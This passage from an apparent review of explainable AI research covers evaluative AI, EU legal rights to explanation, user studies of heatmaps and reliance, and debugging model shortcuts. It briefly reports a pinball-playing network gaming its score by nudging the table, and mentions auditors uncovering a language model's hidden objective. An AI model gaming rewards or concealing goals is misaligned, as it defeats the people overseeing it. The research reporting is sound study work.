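Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions from an image and information about the patient. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis. The doctor asks about basal cell carcinoma. The tool lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask about melanoma, and makes the final diagnosis without a recommendation from the tool.

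One existing technique that Miller thinks could supply this information is the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis $h$ and a finding $e$, it is

$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose that bleeding occurs in 60% of basal cell carcinomas and 20% of the other lesions under consideration. Bleeding then triples the odds of carcinoma. If itching occurs in 10% of carcinomas and 20% of the others, it halves the odds. If the starting odds are 1 to 2, the two findings together raise them to 3 to 4, as long as bleeding and itching are independent within each group. Taking natural logarithms turns these factors into weights of 1.10 and −0.69, which the tool can add.

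Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts make decisions. In Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The best trainees quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. A tool that only gives reasons for its own recommendation does not help with that search.

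Evaluative AI suits important decisions that a person is responsible for and has time to think about. Miller accepts that recommendations may be better when an organisation has to make decisions on a large scale. People may ignore evidence just as they ignore explanations, and weighing several options takes more effort than accepting one. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions.

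Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, suggest why people may not use the information. They argue that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more. Someone planning their finances with an AI assistant might skip a section on the plan's limitations because it would make them anxious, even though it is the part they most need to read. Evaluative AI makes such information easier to avoid because it gives people control over what they see.

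The evidence can also be misleading. Miller lists feature importance as a possible source of evidence, so a tool might present a suppressor variable, such as a patient's age, as evidence against a disease. Narrowing down the options is also risky, because if the correct diagnosis is one of the four that the tool does not highlight, the doctor has less reason to ask about it.

The "dead" in Miller's title refers only to explaining recommendations for some kinds of decision, not to explainable AI as a whole. Miller counts evaluative AI as a form of explainable AI and expects it to use many existing methods.

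### Explanations that EU law requires

Law can provide the definition of purpose that Moshkovitz and colleagues find missing. In the xxAI book's chapter on law, Philipp Hacker and Jan-Hendrik Passoth show that the purpose of an explanation varies between areas of law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, explanations should enable people to exercise their rights. Contract, tort and banking law can instead require technical explanations that help an organisation check its own models. *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024) also looks at European law beyond the AI Act, because discussion of the Act has overshadowed other areas of law.

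In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified what the GDPR requires. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain personal data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court hearing the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

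That court had appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different standard, ruling that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them give their views on an automated decision and contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be sufficiently concise and understandable, but a company must still explain its decision even when the calculation is complicated. The court added that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far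 different data would have changed the result.

The last suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The company might tell CK that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. It could find this out by rerunning the assessment with altered data. SHAP scores alone would not reliably give her this information.

The purpose of an explanation also affects which counterfactuals are useful. Telling CK that she would have passed if she had been older would be useless as advice, but it might help her contest the decision because it would reveal that her age had counted against her.

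An interpretable model does not automatically meet this standard. A company could probably give an applicant Rudin's list of three rules, but a formula with 130 factors would be too complex even if every factor were public. The explanation must also be faithful, because it has to describe the procedure the company actually applied. CK could not have checked whether it did on her own. If a company says the details are a trade secret, it has to give them to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

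The EU AI Act's Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

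If a bank employee rejects an application after seeing an AI system's score, for instance, the bank might have to say how much the employee relied on the score and which facts were decisive. A heatmap or a list of SHAP values would not show how much the employee relied on the score, because it describes only the model. The bank may also have bought the system from another company and have no access to its internal workings.

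The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and amendments adopted that summer left the right to an explanation in Article 86 unchanged. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk will now apply only from 2 December 2027. The right therefore formally applies already, but it is doubtful whether people can use it before then.

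Even after that date, many systems may be exempt. Under the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), high-risk systems already in use before the new rules apply fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### Whether useful methods come before theory

Some researchers may think that existing methods are too flawed to be worth building a theory on. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that they want goals and tests for future methods, not just theorems about current ones. Others may prefer quick methods that help practitioners now, since foundational work can take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that a sound framework would save researchers from spending those years on dead ends.

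The most serious objection is that in machine learning, useful methods usually come before theory. Researchers built deep networks long before anyone could explain why they worked so well, and explainability might develop the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of predictions on shared tests. Explainable AI has no comparable measure, so more methods would probably add to the confusion.

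This is a good argument for shared tests, but a weaker one for settling definitions first. Researchers improved image classifiers without a formal definition of a lighthouse, because ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, was enough to show which classifier was better. AxBench showed that simple methods were better than sparse autoencoders at steering language models, without settling what a "concept" is. Moshkovitz and colleagues themselves ask what could play ImageNet's role for explainability.

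Sometimes a method also has to exist before researchers can find out what people need, because people must have a prototype to comment on. Ehsan and Riedl built a system that gives spoken-style reasons for the moves of an AI agent playing *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. The first version learned from 225 explanations by 12 players, plus artificial sentences based on them. When 53 people compared it with two other styles of explanation, their comments showed that they cared whether the reasons were understandable and relatable. Ehsan and Riedl used these findings to design their next study, in which 60 players provided more than 2,000 explanations.

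The second study also shows the danger of improving a method without a clear aim. One version of the system used only the part of the screen that the agent took into account. Another used the whole screen, so it could mention things that had no influence on the agent's move. Viewers generally preferred more detailed reasons, which the whole-screen version was designed to give. A team that judged its explanations only by viewers' preferences could therefore make them less faithful with every new version.

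## Whether explanations help people understand and judge models

The viewers in Ehsan and Riedl's study preferred detailed reasons, but people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. User studies measure at least three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Forward simulation tests whether people can predict what a model will output. Appropriate reliance means following a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Perceived understanding is how well people think they understand the model, and researchers measure it with questionnaires.

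People can be good at predicting a model's outputs but bad at judging whether they are right, or the reverse. A doctor who knows that a model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80 can predict its outputs for those patients, but will use it well only if she also realises that the rule is medically wrong. Another doctor may reject a wrong diagnosis because the X-ray looks normal, without knowing how the model reached it. Either doctor may or may not feel that they understand the model.

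### Predicting what a model will do

In a forward simulation test, participants study examples of a model's behaviour and then predict its outputs for new inputs, including any wrong ones. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran an early comparison of this kind, testing five kinds of explanation, including LIME, on classifiers of text and tabular data. They measured how well people predicted the models' outputs before and after studying explanations. LIME helped with tabular data, and explanations based on prototypes helped people predict a model's output for a changed input. They found little clear evidence that the other explanations helped. Participants' ratings did not predict how useful the explanations were.

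Colin and colleagues tested heatmaps for image classifiers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They found no clear link between a heatmap's faithfulness score and how well people predicted the model's answers, and on some datasets people did worse with the more faithful heatmaps. But the methods they compared differed in how complicated their heatmaps looked. People can also often guess a classifier's answer just by recognising what is in the picture.

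*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment without these two problems. The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them line charts that a simulated AI had sorted into class A and class B. Each line had 200 points and rose and fell at random, with a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added in one 30-point stretch. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the important stretch was hard to find by eye.

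A heatmap over the chart marked the important stretch but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants had to work out the rule themselves from the line under the highlight. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other three groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the important stretch.

Each participant made 20 practice predictions, each followed by the simulated AI's answer, and then 20 test predictions without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. They then described the pattern they thought the AI used.

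| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average test accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% correctness than with fully correct explanations, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. At 85%, accuracy was 6.6 points lower, but the result was inconclusive because the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%.

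They interpret this pattern as a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which further errors make little difference. A simpler reading is that accuracy fell steadily until people were almost guessing, and then had no further to fall. Accuracy fell by similar amounts between the 100% and 85% levels and between the 85% and 70% levels, which fits this reading just as well.

People did surprisingly badly with the 70% explanations, given that the highlight still covered 21 of the 30 important points. Misplaced highlights may have stopped people from discovering the rule, since only the group with fully correct explanations did clearly better than chance during practice, starting at about the seventh prediction. Someone who already knew the rule could probably have used a highlight that was slightly off.

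Correct explanations were not enough for everyone either. In the group that received them, 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the right pattern; nine named a wrong one and two named none. Some may have learned a rule they could not put into words, since the charts were abstract and unfamiliar. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured regions and not the line underneath.

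Every group received some explanation, so the experiment measures the harm done by errors in an explanation, not the benefit of having one. The simulated AI was also always right, so learning how it worked was the same as learning the task. The results give developers a good reason to avoid badly wrong heatmaps, but they do not show that raising a faithfulness score by a few points will help anyone, particularly since most such scores do not measure where the highlights are.

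### Feeling that one understands

When the explanations were fully correct, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. That fell to 40% when the explanations were 70% correct and 37% when they were 55% correct, although both of these groups scored close to chance on the test. Self-ratings correlated weakly to moderately with test accuracy (0.28 to 0.43) in the fully correct group, but most correlations were near zero in the other groups. A questionnaire would therefore give developers the least information when explanations are poor, which is when a warning would be most useful.

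People can draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants mostly read the explanations correctly when these contained the information they needed, but often made a plausible assumption when it was missing. For example, some saw a curve of how the score would change as one feature varied and took its shape as evidence of the feature's importance.

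Xuan and colleagues also describe a user who sees that a feature counted against an applicant and concludes that a higher value would improve the outcome. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that nobody can reliably draw such conclusions from SHAP scores. But a bar chart of the scores includes no warning about this, so even a careful reader could make the mistake.

Giving participants more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct their misunderstandings. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out what the current explanation cannot show before offering one that can answer the question. In an online study with 316 participants, this chatbot made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The study tested whether people understood the explanations, but not whether they made better decisions with them.

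### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice

A person can make better decisions with a model's help without getting any better at judging its advice. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person working alone is right in 60, and is equally likely to be right whether or not the model is. They disagree in 44 cases, of which the model is right in 32 and the person in 12. The person's final accuracy depends on which of these 44 cases they switch to the model's answer in.

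| How the person handles disagreements | Good advice accepted (of 32) | Bad advice accepted (of 12) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches half the time | 16 | 6 | 70% |
| Switches three quarters of the time | 24 | 9 | 75% |
| Switches mostly when the model is right | 24 | 3 | 81% |

An explanation that only makes the person more trusting could move them from the first row to the second. Accuracy would rise by five points, and a researcher might conclude that the explanation had worked, even though the person now accepts more bad advice. The third row is the only one that shows more appropriate reliance, and the only one in which the person does better than the model alone.

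*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, tested explanations using an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that simply trusting it more would bring little benefit. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. People and the AI together did better than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

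A study that includes only correct advice cannot detect this effect. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, which it acknowledges as a limitation. Participants who accepted all the advice would therefore have appeared to judge the AI very well.

Other studies have separated the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of an image. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

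### The trial with biased advice

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. Their trial, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant judged whether the patients in nine cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each case included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray.

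Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to receive AI predictions with explanations and 231 to receive the predictions alone. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist.

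Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with the resulting accuracy in brackets.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (75.9%) | +4.4 (77.4%) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (61.7%) | −9.1 (63.9%) |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy by 14.2 percentage points compared with the standard model when they saw no explanation, and by 13.5 points when they saw a heatmap. Heatmaps were associated with slightly higher accuracy, by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.2 points with the biased one, but they did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice.

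The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. In one case, the patient did not have pneumonia, and the heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour had expected participants to notice such faults and stop relying on the model.

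This is strong evidence against the idea that clinicians will catch a biased model if they can see a heatmap, which has influenced guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. The trial was a web survey of clinicians who were younger than average, so clinicians treating real patients might be more careful. It also tested only heatmaps. To use one, a clinician has to know what the colours mean, notice that they are in the wrong place, and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. A plain statement that the model was relying on the patient's age would remove the first two steps, but the trial did not test whether that would work better.

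### Averages over many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper compared results across tasks using Hedges' $g$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction for sample size. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a $g$ of 0.5 means a difference of about 5 points.

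Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI did better than people alone ($g$ = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI ($g$ = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The team suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide tasks between people and AI.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. In one set of experiments with the same AI accuracy and the same type of participants, people detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement. If so, it is hard to make explanations useful, because the people who most need help judging an AI's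 advice are often the least able to judge its reasons.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of these experiments gave people no chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants find out the correct answer after each case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the data and compared human–AI teams with either the human or the AI alone, whichever performed better.

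The teams did clearly worse when participants had explanations but no feedback ($g$ = −0.31). With both, the estimate was 0.30, but its uncertainty interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason for this pattern is that feedback lets people learn which kinds of explanation tend to accompany wrong answers.

The positive estimate is based on only 24 results, and none of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. Feedback may also be hard to provide where it matters most. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court, and a doctor may learn the correct diagnosis only months later.

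Explanations have had better results in more recent experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, and plan to update the analysis automatically. As before, people with AI did better overall than people alone ($g$ = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g$ = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

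This finding does not show that explanations improve people's judgement of AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the comparison exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. A larger gain over people alone could also come from people trusting a strong AI more often, as in the second row of the earlier table. A language model's explanation may also contain facts about the task, which a reader can use to find the right answer without learning anything about how the model works.

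### Concepts that users can inspect and change

Models that are interpretable by design also need testing with people. Koh and colleagues had shown that concept bottleneck models become more accurate when a computer replaces wrong concept values with the true ones. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked people to make the replacements instead in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*.

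In their larger study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of blackjack. From the second game on, a model suggested a move based on the cards. Its concepts included the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some participants had a model that was right 98.9% of the time in tests, and others had one that was right 81.3% of the time. The table shows how often players chose the best move. Without any AI, they did so 74.4% of the time.

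| | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Seeing the concepts improved accuracy, but the evidence is fairly weak. Each group had only about 13 people, and the result was significant ($p = 0.042$) in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement. A two-sided test, which also checks for a decline, would have given a $p$ of about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Even the best group did worse than a player who always followed the more accurate model.

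Being able to change concepts brought no significant further gain. Of the 52 people who could change them, 23 did, and only 29 of their 243 changes altered the suggested move. People who changed concepts agreed with the model more often, but this improved their accuracy only when they had the less accurate model. Furby and colleagues concluded that interacting with a model in this way can lead people to trust it too much.

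In their other study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology looked at 10 images and had to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on seven of the images. When the doctors didn't change any concepts, they agreed with the model about 82% of the time, which suggests they trusted it too much. When they changed a concept, they had agreed with the model's original answer only 66% of the time.

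Furby and colleagues take this to mean that changing concepts helped doctors adjust their trust to the model's real accuracy. But doctors chose when to change concepts, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the model. Those who used the feature were about as accurate as those who did not (78.6% versus 78.0%).

The doctors' corrections made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than a person would. A doctor may therefore agree with every concept on the list and still misunderstand how the model combines them.

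### When explanations have helped

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people compare the effort of checking an AI's answer with the effort of doing the task themselves or simply trusting the AI. In their experiments, people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations led them to accept fewer wrong answers when a maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check. A heatmap on an X-ray does not save effort in this way, because the clinician still has to decide whether the highlighted area shows a disease.

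Explanations written by language models can make checking easy. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents. In one part of each match, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and then gave a final answer.

One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence and explained its answer clearly. Anyone who knows that boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9 can check that element 7, nitrogen, is correct. The players had already chosen nitrogen and kept it.

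Teams working with AI did better than the players or the agents alone. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. Gor and colleagues did not randomly assign the explanations, which the agents wrote themselves, so the better explanations may have come from better agents. The features that made players trust an explanation, such as quotations, differed from those that indicated a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning, so a wrong answer with a well-chosen quotation could be persuasive.

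The quiz players had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, which can also reduce excessive trust. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that compared simple explanations with three designs that make people think for themselves, one of which asked them to decide first. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did because they changed the order of the steps rather than the content of the explanations, but participants liked them less.

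Committing to an answer first has a disadvantage, because people become attached to it. When one of the two AI agents in the quiz agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt a correct alternative 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Providing an explanation does not ensure that people read it. Spillner and colleagues asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's own 73%. In one case, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

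Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. They also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read further. Across all cases, people spent about half as much time on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This saves effort, but it makes people unlikely to discover from an explanation a mistake that they share with the model.

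### Lay participants and artificial tasks

Most of these experiments use a proxy task, such as predicting how an AI will classify random lines, in place of the task researchers care about. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which results from proxy tasks did not predict how well people made actual decisions with an AI's help. One likely reason is that people must study the explanation to predict the AI's output, but can ignore it when making a diagnosis and look at the patient instead.

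Baer and colleagues defend their task as a minimum requirement, arguing that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they do not help people predict a very simple AI under controlled conditions. This is reasonable for explanations that fail the test, though an expert might still understand a highlighted region that means nothing to a layperson. Passing the test, however, does not show that an explanation will improve decisions in practice.

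Lay participants may also respond differently from professionals. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online work platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which counterfactual explanations did better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But none of the 118 participants was an expert, so the result may not apply to radiologists.

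Studies with professionals are more relevant but usually smaller, which makes modest benefits hard to detect. The 35 neurosurgeons made 875 readings in each condition. If we treat these as independent, the margin of error for the heatmap's effect is about three percentage points. The measured gain was 0.8 points, so the heatmap could have had no effect or prevented two or three wrong readings in every hundred.

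## Whether explanations help find and correct faults in models

Unlike a clinician, a developer can look at thousands of outputs, test a suspicion by editing the inputs, and retrain the model. Explanations may therefore help developers even though they gave little help to the neurosurgeons. But after a heatmap exposes a shortcut, the developer still has to remove it, and many correction methods work only if the developer already knows what the shortcut is.

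### The copyright tag on the horses

The best-known Clever Hans effect in image recognition involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of an image. Both recognised horses very accurately.

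The heatmaps, made with LRP, showed that the two classifiers recognized horses in different ways. The most relevant pixels for the deep network belonged to the horse and its rider, while those for the Fisher vector classifier were mostly in the lower left corner, which contained a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag, which was distinctive of that class. Nobody had noticed it, since people rarely look through every image in a large collection.

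When the researchers then cut the tag out of photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse became much weaker, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better proof of the fault than the heatmap, but the heatmap showed the researchers what to edit. An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

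Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played an Atari pinball game better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. When the researchers watched the games, they found that the network scored endlessly by nudging the virtual table, which would soon trigger the tilt penalty on a real machine. Anyone watching closely could have spotted this trick without a heatmap, but the copyright tag was much easier to miss.

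### Grouping heatmaps with SpRAy

Looking at heatmaps one by one takes too long for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed SpRAy (Spectral Relevance Analysis), which sorts the heatmaps for a class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image in the class.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar they are and divide them into clusters.
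4. Show the clusters to a person, who decides whether each one reflects a sensible way of recognising the class.

A common measure of the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|h_i - h_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose that each heatmap has only two regions, the horse and the lower left corner, and that three images have the scores (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). With $\sigma = 0.5$, the first two images have a similarity of 0.96, while the first and the last have a similarity of only 0.08.

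SpRAy treats these similarities as links between images and looks for groups of images that are strongly linked to each other and weakly linked to the rest. It finds the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. Four groups with no links between them would give exactly four zero eigenvalues, so a clear jump after the four smallest eigenvalues suggests four groups.

The horse photographs formed four groups. In one, the Fisher vector classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the other two, it relied on the copyright tag; one group had upright pictures and the other had landscape pictures.

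SpRAy also exposed a fault in the deep network that the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so a program pads the edges of other images. In aeroplane pictures, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. When the researchers padded the images differently, the network's output changed considerably.

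The aeroplane case is good evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. However, the people who recognised it had invented SpRAy, and nobody knows how many other shortcuts the method missed.

### Faults that people notice and faults they miss

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could use heatmaps to find faults in models. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, the model's answers and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

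One model was sound. Another had learned to recognise breeds by the background, because the researchers had replaced the backgrounds in its training pictures. A third had learned from wrong labels. The table shows the median ratings for each type of heatmap.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

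Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. They also relied on the answers to reject a model with a randomised top layer and a model that had to classify unfamiliar breeds.

Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for the background model did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the model. The heatmaps showed the fault, but people were unsure how to interpret it. Because everyone saw heatmaps, the study does not show how many people would have recommended the model without them.

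In a separate test without participants, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on birds against the sky and dogs against a bamboo forest. It classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, showing that it relied on them, and the heatmaps correctly gave weight to the background. Heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. When one network had learned a picture's correct label and another had learned a wrong one, the similarity between their heatmaps for that picture was still between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical.

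### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Someone who already suspects a shortcut can choose images that contain it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined how much this prior suspicion matters. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and told only some of them about possible shortcuts.

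Some participants saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores from TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) or the training images that had most influenced an output. To use TCAV, a developer collects images with a concept, such as a hospital tag, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction for the concept, and TCAV measures whether moving in that direction raises the score for a class.

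The participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale as before. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

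Only people who had been warned about possible shortcuts and had concept scores rated the faulty model below 3, the neutral rating. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the explanations was effective for people who had not been warned. This conclusion is a little harsh, because unwarned participants with heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. Such a difference might lead a careful team to investigate, but a neutral rating would not stop a company from releasing the model.

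Tests without participants help to explain these results. Adebayo and colleagues added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training images. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. They then measured how closely each heatmap matched an ideal one that marked only the cue.

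For dog pictures with a tag, integrated gradients scored 0.79 on the faulty model and 0.77 on the sound one. The heatmaps therefore highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. The scores differed more for hand X-rays, at 0.67 on the faulty model and 0.46 on the sound one. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation tests, was best at highlighting tags that a model used, but also the most likely to highlight tags that a sound model ignored.

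Concept scores produced fewer false alarms, but TCAV tests only the concepts someone thinks of. Heatmaps have a similar limitation, because they can highlight a tag only in images that contain one. If 2% of the images have a tag, a developer who looks at 20 random heatmaps has a 67% chance of seeing no tags. Both methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers tested for it directly.

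*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. A good score would not contradict the user studies, because an explanation may contain evidence of a shortcut that people fail to notice. Access to more than explanations also helps. The teams that found a language model's hidden objective did not know it in advance, but they could search the training data.

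### How SpRAy performs on known shortcuts

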